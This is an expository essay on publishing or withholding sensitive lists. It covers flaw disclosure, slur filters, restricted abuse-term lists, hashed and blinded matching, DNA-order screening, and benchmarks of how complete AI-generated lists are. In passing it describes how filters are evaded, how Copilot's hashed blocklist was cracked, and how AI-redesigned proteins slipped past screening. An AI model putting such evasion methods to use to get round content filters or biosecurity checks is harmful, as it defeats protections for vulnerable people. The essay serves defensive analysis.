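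Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw only after its disclosure window closes. It follows what it describes as the usual convention of waiting 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out sooner. Until then, its public ledger shows a coded fingerprint of each finding, and later also its status and severity. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw, but outsiders can eventually use it to check that Anthropic hasn't changed its account.

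Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company's answer to questions about the data amounted to "trust us". The ledger is a partial response because it lets people check old findings, but they still have to take Anthropic's word for the number and seriousness of the flaws whose details remain secret.

Strict deadlines would also be hard to apply to a backlog of this size, because they can put pressure on a slow company but can't give volunteer maintainers more time. Ninety days after May 22, a 90-day deadline would have passed for all 1,596 flaws in the first set of figures. Even if all 629 patches known by November had been for those flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch, apart from any reports that Anthropic had withdrawn as mistaken. Under a rule like Project Zero's, the details of those unpatched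 flaws would all be public.

There is a good case for publishing anyway if attackers have similar models, because they can find many of the same flaws and secrecy mostly keeps users from protecting themselves. But publication would give attackers without such models hundreds of flaws they might never have found. Anthropic could limit the harm by reporting the worst flaws first and including a tested patch with each report, so that maintainers had less work to do.

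### Weaknesses that have no simple patch

Mathematical weaknesses in cryptography are harder still, because no single maker can fix them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* publicly described two improved attacks, one on the proposed digital signature scheme HAWK and the other on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so researchers could learn from the details without putting users at risk.

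The companies were much more guarded in December about weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

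The companies did publish the remedy, which is to switch to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. These rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. The companies urged everyone to switch sooner, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Defenders can switch without knowing how the attack works, but the details would help an attacker a great deal.

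The approach has drawbacks. A hospital deciding whether to spend money on an early switch can't judge the urgency for itself, and rival laboratories learn from the announcement that there is something to find. But defenders would have had less reason to hurry if nothing had been announced. Anthropic and OpenAI also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research, so the secret may not last long.

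### Applying these lessons to other lists

CISA's conditions for its public catalog are a useful starting point for other lists: attackers already know the items, a remedy exists, and defenders can apply it. A list doesn't always have to meet all three. The techniques in ATT&CK have no permanent fix, but the list is public because attackers know them and defenders can watch for them. The December announcement shows that defenders can sometimes act on the remedy alone.

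A general list of shoplifting methods is much like ATT&CK. Thieves know many of the methods, and shop owners can watch for them even though nobody can make them impossible. A list of gaps in one company's refund policy is closer to a bug database. The company can close each gap by rewriting a clause, so it makes sense for the compliance officer to see the whole list first. Publishing the list would do much less harm after the rewrite.

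Spellings of a slur could fall into either group. People who use a spelling already know it, and a moderator can add it to a filter in minutes. But a list of the spellings that a particular forum's filter misses is a small set of unfixed flaws until the moderator updates the filter.

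## Why do moderators publish some word lists and restrict others?

The simplest word filter blocks words that exactly match an entry on a list. A user can get past it by changing a single character, so moderators also want the list to include variants. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing Scientific Publications* (Nozza and Hovy, 2023) describes the usual tricks, which are replacing letters with digits or symbols, putting punctuation between letters, and swapping or dropping characters.

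The number of possible variants grows quickly. In a six-letter word, four of the letters might each have three common look-alikes. Each of those letters can then appear in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 spellings. If a user can also choose whether to put a dot in each of the five gaps between letters, the total is 256 × 32 = 8,192. A moderator can match all of these with a single pattern, called a regular expression, but the pattern would miss a spelling with a dropped letter or an unfamiliar symbol. A short list of the substitutions people use may therefore help this moderator more than a long list of spellings.

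Filters can also match a listed word inside a longer word. This partial matching catches plurals and compounds, but it blocks harmless words too. In April 1996, AOL's filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Such errors are called the Scunthorpe problem.

Every variant added to a word list is another chance for a false match. Suppose a forum gets 100,000 posts a day, and 100 of them contain a disguised slur. A longer list catches 90 of these instead of 60, but also flags one innocent post in 200. Moderators then have to sort through about 500 false alarms a day to find the 90 real cases.

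### Lists that anyone can read

Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) is one of the most widely reused lists of offensive words. The stock photo company wanted to keep certain words out of its search suggestions, and chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admits that the answers are subjective and invites the public to add words. The list covers 27 languages and has about 400 English entries.

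Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained. A successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, combines it with many other public lists and has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its English file has 12,996 entries, including many variant spellings. Anyone who wants to insult people can download this list for free, so a list of slurs from an AI model would add little.

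IFTAS, a group that supports volunteer moderators, takes the opposite approach. Its *Shared Vocabulary* includes a "minimum necessary list" of 35 entries, meant mainly for checking usernames and hashtags. IFTAS advises against using the list for partial matching or for suppressing language in general. Its guide to other open lists warns that filters can't distinguish an insult from a person's account of being insulted, and that some groups have reclaimed words once used against them.

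Even long lists have gaps. Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh (2022), in *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons*, compared twelve English lists with their own set of 115 words related to gender and sexual minorities, 28 of them pejorative. No list contained more than 15 of the pejorative words. Several lists contained neutral words such as "gay", which appeared on more lists than some strong obscenities did. The makers of four lists, including Shutterstock's, did not say how they chose or checked the words.

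Printing slurs can also hurt readers, even if it doesn't help abusers. Nozza and Hovy surveyed 150 research papers and found that researchers often, but inconsistently, mask English profanities with asterisks. Masking spares readers and limits the spread of the words, but non-native speakers often can't tell what the masked word is. To solve this, Nozza and Hovy published a list of 203 profanities in five languages, with the masked and unmasked forms of each.

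### What happened when engineers reused an open list

The best-documented harm from Shutterstock's list came when Google researchers reused it to clean C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. They deleted every page that contained any word on the list.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what this step had removed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The step cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million. The removed documents made up 7.6% of the collection but contained 21% of the text, and on average they were more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. This is expected if a single listed word is enough to delete a page. If one word in 5,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has about an 8% chance of deletion, compared with about 24% for a 1,400-word page.

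When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate each document's dialect. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so it probably mislabeled some pages, but the gap is large.

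Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Ramesh and colleagues found none of their 87 neutral words on Shutterstock's list, but the list does include "sex", which probably explains why pages about same-sex marriage were among those deleted.

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build such datasets. Blocking a word can make sense for search suggestions but do harm when filtering training data. People can still type a word that isn't suggested, but a model can't learn from deleted pages.

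Several later datasets rely on trained classifiers, which score a whole passage instead of looking for single words. *Dolma* (2024) used one classifier for hateful text and another for text unsuitable for work. A strict setting removed 29–35% of the content, and a lenient one removed 5.5–7.3%. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) kept a list of 36,289 words, meant to exclude any that would delete too much text, and added classifiers to catch what the list missed. *Apertus* (2025) trained a separate classifier for each language and dropped the 5% of documents with the worst scores.

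Classifiers can be biased too. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on sentences that mentioned real people. Shutterstock's list removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. A classifier similar to Dolma's removed far fewer sentences but was three times as likely to remove one about a Western woman (0.9%) as one about a Western man (0.3%).

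Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to disclose their filtering code or its results. Outsiders can't inspect a classifier that a company keeps private the way they can open Shutterstock's list and see that it includes "sex".

### Lists that only members can read

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, does not publish its list of the terms offenders use to search for such material. It sends the list to its members each month. The list had 453 terms in 2019 and 5,247 in December 2020, according to IWF's *Keywords list*.

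The list grew so much because analysts had spent months deciphering offenders' slang. IWF (2020) explains that they read chat logs and newsgroups but were not allowed to ask anyone for information. Many of the terms look like ordinary searches. Some count as keywords only when they appear with another word on the list, an example of data association.

Organizations get the list by becoming members. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* reports that more than 200 members used the charity's services in 2025. Members can use the keywords to filter search results, moderate chats and flag files for investigation. Thorn, a US child-safety nonprofit, runs a similar keyword hub for technology companies.

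The Tech Coalition, an industry group, gives more detail about how it vets applicants. Its Lantern program lets companies warn each other about accounts, links, files and words connected with child sexual exploitation. The group's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 shared items for the year, including 32,729 keywords and prompts for AI image generators and similar tools.

To join, a company must show that it has a team able to investigate by hand and a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their information. It must also sign a legal agreement with the other participants. Every year it must complete training and a compliance review. Of the 31 companies enrolled at the end of 2025, 30 had completed both, and the other had joined only in late December.

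Participants in Lantern may act on a shared term only after they find a violation of their own rules. This safeguard matters because innocent people use many of the same words. Companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 with Lantern's help, but that total covers every kind of shared item, so it doesn't show how useful the keywords were.

Vetting can't make a widely shared list completely safe. If 200 organizations hold a list and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. With 31 organizations, it is 14%. Hashing and related methods can reduce this risk by letting a company check for matches without reading the list.

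### Is the difference due to the words themselves?

Length doesn't explain which lists are open, since the longest English list in the table is open and a much shorter one is restricted.

| List | Size | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| IFTAS | 35 entries | Anyone |
| Shutterstock, English | 403 entries | Anyone |
| Successor to Shutterstock's list, English | 12,996 entries | Anyone |
| IWF, December 2020 | 5,247 entries | Members |
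| Tech Coalition's Lantern, shared in 2025 | 32,729 keywords and AI prompts | Vetted companies |

A more plausible explanation is that abusers learn little from a list of slurs, while anyone who learns a coded search term can use it to go directly to illegal material. Slurs wound because people recognize them, so most are common knowledge. Offenders find coded terms useful because most people don't know what they mean.

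If this is right, the restricted lists are weak evidence of aggregation risk. A single coded term could lead a newcomer to the material, so moderators would have good reason to withhold even a list with one entry. Most of the danger comes from the individual terms, though a full list adds some, because an offender whose search is blocked can try the next term and because some words matter only in combination.

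IFTAS publishes its list openly even though a few of the 35 entries relate to child abuse, probably because those terms are already widely known. A newcomer would learn little from them, while a volunteer moderator who failed to recognize one in a username could miss a serious problem. Whether to restrict a term depends on how obscure it is as well as on its subject.

A Wikipedia edit filter checks each change against a rule before Wikipedia saves it, and can warn the editor, tag the change or reject it. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) found that, as of January 2019, 593 of the 954 filters ever created on English Wikipedia were hidden from the public, including 91 of the 201 active ones.

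The developers planned to hide every filter, but Wikipedia's editors objected. They agreed on a guideline that allows hiding only where necessary, for example when a persistent vandal might read a filter to get around it. The filter managers have sometimes broken this guideline by hiding filters against common vandal phrases and against people who replace pages with obscenities, although they usually made these filters public later.

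These words are not dangerous, and Wikipedia has a public article listing ethnic slurs. Its sister project Wiktionary has a public category of derogatory English terms, in which Ramesh and colleagues counted 4,738 entries. Yet the same volunteer community hides some of the rules that catch offensive words. The risk comes from revealing what the defender checks, as when a banned forum user learns which spellings a filter blocks.

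This gives moderators a second reason to keep a list secret, which can apply even to ordinary words. It probably applies to the IWF's keywords too, since an offender who saw the list would know which terms to stop using.

Wikipedia's editors also have a saying about not giving people ideas. In Wikipedia's *Don't stuff beans up your nose*, a mother tells her son not to eat all the chocolate, spill the milk, throw stones at the cow or fall down the well. These warnings do no harm because he has already done all four. Only her last warning, not to stuff beans up his nose, causes harm, because the idea had never occurred to him and he tries it at once.

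The essay is a joke and not official policy, but editors now cite it when they decline to discuss their anti-abuse methods in public. The story supports secrecy about tricks that nobody has tried, but not about a filter for phrases that vandals already use every day, unless knowing the exact rule would help them evade it.

### Do people change their spelling because they know the rules?

The best-known evidence on evasion comes from Instagram, which banned searches for some hashtags that promote eating disorders. A 2016 study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 found that users had switched to altered spellings, which became more complex over time, and that communities using these spellings showed 15–30% more participation and support. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) adds that posts with altered tags discussed self-harm,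 isolation and thoughts of suicide more often.

This doesn't show that publishing a list of banned words causes evasion. Users could discover a ban by searching for the hashtag, even if Instagram never announced it. People who bother to learn an altered hashtag may also have been more committed from the start, which could explain the higher participation.

Evasion may not be the only motive. *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examines more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community. It treats unusual spelling as a practice that builds solidarity and sets members apart from outsiders. Newcomers used the most extreme spellings, and posts with more extreme spellings received more likes. Evasion alone would not require such spellings, because changing one letter is enough to get past a ban on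 a single spelling.

People also evade rules they have never seen. In a 2023 study of TikTok, Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 creators who altered words to avoid moderation. The creators largely guessed how TikTok's software would analyze their videos. They wanted to avoid restrictions they considered unfair while keeping the videos easy to find.

Restricted lists also go out of date. IWF calls its work an "arms race" because offenders' language keeps changing. Tech Coalition reports that some shared signals stop working as offenders adapt, even though it restricts access to them. Offenders can therefore evade lists that were never published, but publication might help them do it faster.

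How much time a published list saves someone evading a filter depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of the 100 spellings that a user can think of. If the moderator publishes the list, the user can get through on the first try. If the list is secret, a user who tries spellings at random needs about nine attempts on average, which is little trouble if blocked posts have no consequences.

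But suppose the forum suspends an account after three blocked posts, and the user can't easily open another. The chance of finding a working spelling before the suspension is only 27%. If the filter blocks 99 of the 100 spellings, the chance is 3%. Secrecy therefore helps most when the filter already blocks most spellings and users have few attempts.

A moderator could measure the effect of publication by blocking 200 spellings, publishing a random half of them, and comparing how quickly users abandoned the published and unpublished ones. None of the studies described here did this. The experiment would be reasonable with ordinary insults, but not with search terms for abuse material.

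Some defenses work just as well when everyone knows which words trigger them. For example, Chancellor suggested letting people search for the harmful hashtags but showing them links to help organizations first, or offering terms related to recovery.

### Contesting a hidden rule

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to follow the rules. In October 2021, the news site The Intercept published a leaked copy of Facebook's list of "dangerous individuals and organizations", which had more than 4,000 entries. Facebook removed posts that praised or supported people and groups on the list, but users could not look up who was on it.

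Facebook had argued that publishing the list would endanger its employees and help banned groups get around the rules. The Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its moderation decisions, had already recommended in January 2021 that Facebook publish the whole list or at least give examples. The recommendation came in a case about a post that Facebook had removed because it contained a quotation attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. The Board overturned the removal and found that the rules were not clear enough to users.

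The argument about evasion seems weak for many of the entries. A group finds out that it is banned when Facebook removes its pages, and nearly 1,000 entries came from a US sanctions list that anyone can read. Keeping these names secret hid the bans more from ordinary users than from the groups. The argument is stronger for aliases, because a group that saw which of its names Facebook had discovered could switch to another. Facebook could have published the main names and withheld the aliases.

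The risk to employees is harder to judge from outside. It could justify secrecy even if the risk of evasion did not, but Facebook gave The Intercept no details of any specific threat.

Errors in a secret list can also go unnoticed. In December 2008, the IWF put a Wikipedia page about a 1976 album on its list of blocked web addresses because the album's cover showed a naked child. The block became public, and the IWF reversed it within days. If the IWF had mistakenly blocked a small website instead, the owner might never have learned why visitors had stopped coming.

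Open lists let outsiders find mistakes their makers missed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the damage to C4 because they knew which words the engineers had used and could rebuild the collection without that filter. In Wikipedia's *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 9* (2021), an editor named nine hidden filters that seemed to target everyday abuse and didn't need to be private, but could judge them only by their titles because their contents were hidden.

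Wikipedia lets people contest a decision without seeing the rule behind it. When a filter rejects a change, the editor gets an error message and can report a mistake. This helps with individual errors, but people can't use it to spot a pattern such as the loss of whole dialects from C4, because each person sees only their own case.

Moderators could also publish a rule after they stop using it, as security researchers publish a flaw after a fix. Vaseva and Müller-Birn write that Wikipedia's filter managers often make a hidden filter public when they delete it, but 384 of the 600 deleted filters in their data were still hidden.

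## Can a list be used without showing what is on it?

A forum that wants to block known illegal images only needs to know whether a newly uploaded file is one of them, so it doesn't need copies of the images. Organizations can often answer yes-or-no questions like this without handing out the list, and the usual method starts with a hash.

A hash is a short string of letters and digits that a computer calculates from a file or a word. The same input always gives the same hash, and running the calculation backwards is not practical. Two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file without showing it to each other.

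### Matching images

Besides its restricted keyword list, the IWF keeps a hash list of child sexual abuse images and videos. The hash list contained 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. An assessor looks at each image or video and grades its severity before the IWF adds its hash to the list. Platforms then hash each upload and block any that match, so their staff don't have to view the image or keep a copy of it.

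IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that changing a single pixel gives an image a different hash, so exact matching misses altered copies. Some platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image changes only slightly. These catch more copies, but they sometimes match an innocent picture.

Nobody can recover the images from exact hashes by guessing. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. But someone who already has a file can hash it and check whether it is on the list, which is a good reason to restrict the hashes too. IWF shares them only with trusted partners in industry and law enforcement.

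### Why words are harder to hide

There are far fewer words than possible images, so hashed words are easier to guess. Suppose a group of moderators hashes a list of 5,000 terms and gives out only the hashes. Anyone who gets the hashes can collect a million candidate words from dictionaries and old chat logs, hash them and look for matches. An ordinary computer can do the hashing and matching in about a second. If the candidates include 4,000 of the 5,000 terms, the person can learn all 4,000.

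Phrases are only slightly safer. The 10,000 most common words form 100 million two-word phrases, which the same computer can test in under two minutes.

GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, came with a list of 1,170 hashed words that it would not accept or produce. NYU's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist there, found the hashes and worked out what was on the list.

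A deliberately slow hash helps a little. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, a million guesses take about 28 hours instead of one second. But a platform hashing 100 million words a day would need about 116 processors running continuously.

### A secret key on a server

A keyed hash is a better defense. It mixes a secret key into the calculation, so people without the key can't hash their guesses. But if every platform had the key, any of them could still test guesses. The key therefore has to stay on a server, which computes hashes on request and limits how many each user can get.

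Blinding hides the words that platforms send to the server by having the platform disguise each one first. Suppose a word corresponds to the number 2 and the server's key is 5, so the keyed hash is 2^5, or 32. The platform picks a random number, 3, and sends 2^3, or 8. The server raises 8 to the fifth power and returns 32,768. The platform takes the cube root and gets 32, the keyed hash, without sending the word itself or receiving the key. With numbers this small, the platform could easily work out the key, so real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which that would take impossibly long.

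Choosing the right limit on requests is hard. At 1,000 requests a day, testing a million words takes nearly three years. But a busy forum might need to check 10,000 new words and misspellings a day, and a limit that high would let a dishonest member finish in 100 days, or in ten days with ten accounts.

Platforms also have to trust whoever runs the server, since the operator could quietly add entries unrelated to the list's purpose. Anyone who gets both the key and the hashed list can go back to guessing what is on it, and if the server goes down, nobody can check anything against the list.

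### Checking a password without sending it

Websites use Have I Been Pwned, a service run by the security specialist Troy Hunt, to check whether a user's chosen password has already leaked. Although the list of leaked passwords needs little protection, the password being checked should stay private, because nobody should have to send a password to a stranger to find out whether it is safe.

Have I Been Pwned's *API Documentation* explains the procedure. The website hashes the password into 40 hexadecimal characters, each with 16 possible values, and sends the service only the first five. Those five characters have 16^5, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and each combination matches a group of leaked passwords. The service returns the other 35 characters of every hash in the group, and the website checks whether the rest of its own hash is among them.

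With a billion stored hashes, a group would contain about 950 candidates. The documented figure is about 800, but the list has grown. Have I Been Pwned's *Synthient Credential Stuffing Threat Data Breach* reports that one collection from 2025 contained 1.3 billion unique passwords, all now searchable. Those alone would average 1,240 per group.

Hunt explains in *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity* that the number of characters sent is a compromise between speed and privacy. The table shows the choices for a list of a billion hashes.

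| Characters sent | Number of groups | Average candidates per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 15,259 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 954 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 60 |

The website learns whether the password has leaked and how often, but it also receives hundreds of hashes it doesn't need. The service learns which group the password belongs to, but not whether it matched anything.

The group can still be a strong clue, because some passwords are much more popular than others. In Hunt's example, the group containing "P@ssw0rd" had 788 entries. That password had appeared 83,129 times in leaked data, while the four others Hunt shows had each appeared one to three times. Suppose the other 787 had appeared an average of ten times. If the service knew the user's password was on the list, it could guess "P@ssw0rd" and be right about 91% of the time. This does little harm if the website then makes the user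 choose another password.

A careless website can reveal more by sending a new request after every keystroke. An observer can then work out the password one character at a time, since there are only about a hundred possibilities for each new character. The documentation recommends waiting until the user has finished typing. The service can also pad its replies with fake entries so that an eavesdropper can't identify the group from the size of an encrypted reply.

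Anyone can still download all the hashes by requesting every group in turn, and the service has no limit on requests. Hunt accepts that people can easily crack the hashes of common passwords, because learning that some unidentified person used one puts nobody at risk. The hashing is mainly meant to protect personal details that ended up on the list by mistake, such as a line containing somebody's email address, phone number and street.

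The same method would work badly for a secret list of 5,000 words. If people check words from a vocabulary of a million, the first five characters of a hash would narrow the choice to about one word, so the service would usually know which word the user was checking. Sending only two characters would hide the word among about 3,900 others, but each reply would contain about 20 of the secret hashes, and a user could collect all 5,000 with 256 requests.

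Other methods can protect both sides. With private set intersection, two parties find out which items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Cloudflare's engineers didn't use it for the password service because, according to the company's *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity*, the methods were new and even the best of them required about as much communication as downloading the whole list.

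### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories have to protect both the list of dangerous sequences they screen against and the sequences their customers send. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how these companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

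The orders may be trade secrets, so customers don't want a screening service to read them. The list is sensitive because it could give an attacker what *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* calls "a roadmap of dangerous sequences". Someone who knew exactly what the list covered would also find it easier to evade screening.

SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, uses blinded keyed hashes to protect both. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Software at the DNA company cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and blinds them. Key servers turn the blinded pieces into keyed hashes, and the company sends these to a database that stores the list in the same hashed form. The database replies that the order is accepted, needs attention or should be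 denied. It also signs a record of which version of the list it used, so the company can later prove it screened the order.

| Who | What they learn in normal operation |
|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, and whether any of it matches the list |
| Key servers | Nothing about the order or the list |
| Database | The order's length, and which hashed entries it matches, if any |

The key is split among five servers, and any three can do the calculation together, so the system keeps working if two are offline. The shares change every week or two, so an attacker has to break into three servers between changes. If each server had an independent 1% chance of a break-in during that time, the chance of a break-in at three or more would be about 1 in 100,000. In practice the servers probably share some weaknesses, since the same foundation is responsible for all of them.

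Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 real orders for genes and shorter pieces of DNA. It would have recommended denying 0.27% of the genes. Thirty of the denials were false alarms, or about 1 in 5,000 genes. The system missed none of the controlled sequences in the test. A laboratory permitted to work on a controlled sequence can order it by attaching a digital exemption approved by the laboratory's biosafety officer.

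In an earlier version of the paper, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) write that "by design, no one" knows the full list of hazards. The scientists who contribute entries know their own, but the system can keep them from seeing one another's. The system would also let a government screen for a new threat without publicly naming it, which avoids what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, independent researchers Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the design requires more trust than this suggests, because the foundation creates the original key, issues the certificates that identify every participant and releases the software. They also found a flaw that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker get around the limit on requests. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed it.

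When Sherman and colleagues reported the flaw, SecureDNA's team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, mainly because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team thought secrecy mattered more for the few discovered recently. On this view, those few account for almost all of the risk that revealing the list would add. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, and note that a much simpler system would be enough if it weren't.

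The team also said it relies on unpublished software to monitor for suspicious behavior, so outsiders can't judge how well the limits on requests would work against a patient attacker.

### When people have to read the data

Checking items against a hidden list can replace showing the list only if the user needs a yes-or-no answer. A moderator who asks an AI model for every spelling of a slur may need only a service that checks posts for those spellings. A shop owner can't use a hashed list of shoplifting methods, because the staff have to understand what to watch for.

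Scientists who want to repeat an experiment also have to see the data. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues faced this problem with a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They had used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, and found that the software that screens DNA orders missed some of the new versions. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the researchers worked with screening companies in confidence and delayed publication until improved software was in wide use, much as security researchers do with software flaws.

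After the fix, Microsoft still had to decide what to do with the data. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that people could check the results and build on them, while others wanted to limit what an attacker could learn.

The researchers divided the material into tiers by how dangerous it was. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the middle tiers contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contains critical software. A researcher who wants access applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and states their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to their request, which includes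 a promise not to disclose the material.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organization will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for the program indefinitely. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, uses the same arrangement for its supplementary data, which are withheld as a potential information hazard.

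Microsoft contrasts this system with "relying on secrecy", but the system still depends on approved scientists not sharing what they receive. A matching service can limit how much each user learns, whereas a scientist who downloads a file can copy all of it. The advantage of tiers is that someone who needs only the summaries never receives the software.

### What a hidden list costs

People outside GitHub learned what was on Copilot's list only because its hashes were easy to break. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". If GitHub had kept a secret key on a server, Dolan-Gavitt could only have tested suspected words one at a time, and might not have thought to test these.

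An operator could allow some checking without publishing the list. For example, it could give an auditor a higher query limit than ordinary users have, and the auditor could submit a million harmless words and publish any that matched. SecureDNA's developers do something similar when they compare their list with public databases of harmless sequences and remove the overlap. Such a test can find entries that don't belong on a list, but it can't show that the auditor's idea of "harmless" is right.

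Hashing makes mistakes on a secret list even harder to notice, because a platform that gets a match sees only that two hashes agree. If one in 10,000 entries on IWF's hash list were wrong, the list would contain about 320 mistakes, and every platform using it would repeat them. IWF tries to prevent such mistakes by having a separate team review the assessors' work.

Small organizations may also find it hard to get access. Only 54 of IWF's more than 200 members subscribed to the hash list in 2025. Some of the others may not need it because they don't host images. But British rules under the Online Safety Act now call for hash matching, so a small platform without access could struggle to comply. IWF's Image Intercept tool extends the service to non-members, according to IWF's *Hashing insights*.

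In principle, private matching should make it easier to admit small organizations, because they never hold the list and so can't leak it. SecureDNA is free, and Baum and colleagues estimate that the servers cost only $15,000 to $30,000 a year to run. But a person who can open many accounts can get around limits on requests, so the operator of a secret word list would still have to check that each small forum was real, and volunteer moderators would have to prove it.

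## How complete and accurate are the lists that AI models write?

Some people can't use a matching service because they need to read the list, and many of them will ask an AI model to write it. The model's list can be incomplete or include items that don't belong.

Precision is the share of items on a list that are correct. Recall, or coverage, is the share of all correct items that the list contains. Suppose 100 shoplifting methods exist and a model lists 80 items, 60 of them real. The list's precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%.

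Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a score called F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R). In this example, F1 is 67%. A model that named one correct method and nothing else would have 100% precision but 1% recall, so its F1 would be 2%.

A reader can estimate how much of a list is correct (its precision) by checking a few items, but can't tell from the list alone what is missing. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark (standard test) for lists of facts, gives the example of an answer that contains no errors but leaves out two of the four correct items.

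### Tests that ask for every answer

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, models that can search the web and use other tools over many steps. Each of the 200 tasks was to produce a complete table. One table, of every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, has 533 rows. The tasks took people 2.3 hours on average. The best agent got the whole table right 5.1% of the time, compared with 20% for people working alone. The agents' recall was well below their precision, so their main fault was leaving things out.

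OpenRouter, which sells access to many AI models, repeated the test with newer models in August 2026. According to its *WideSearch* page, the best setup reached an F1 of 84% on individual table cells, but no setup completed more than 22% of the tables perfectly. Small error rates are enough to make perfect tables rare. If each cell has an independent 99% chance of being right, a 100-cell table has a 37% chance of being perfect, and a 500-cell table has less than a 1% chance.

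*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions, most with shorter answers. One asks for every country with one to two million people that meets certain health criteria. An answer is fully correct only if it includes every right item and nothing else. The best agent at launch got 66% of the questions fully correct. OpenRouter's page for the benchmark reports 77% for Claude Opus 5 in August 2026, and LLM Reference's page lists an F1 of 95% for Kimi K3 in July.

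| Benchmark | Highest F1 | Highest share of perfect answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch, 2025 | 62.2% | 5.1% | Wong and colleagues |
| WideSearch, August 2026 | 84.0% | 22.0% | OpenRouter |
| DeepSearchQA, at launch | 81.9% | 66.1% | Gupta and colleagues |
| DeepSearchQA, July and August 2026 | 95.0% | 77.0% | LLM Reference (F1), OpenRouter (perfect answers) |

The improvement is large, but the rows aren't strictly comparable. OpenRouter let its models read only excerpts from search results, which lowers their scores. Newer models may also have seen the published questions in training, which would raise their scores.

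Agents are better at naming the members of a set (breadth) than at describing them (depth). *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) asked twenty agents for Korean sets, such as every low-cost airline, with details about each member. In one result, F1 was 92.8% for the names but 53.7% for rows in which every detail was also right. This weakness limits a list of shoplifting methods more than a list of slur spellings, because a spelling needs no description. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored research reports on both breadth and depth, and the best of 16 agents reached 57% overall.

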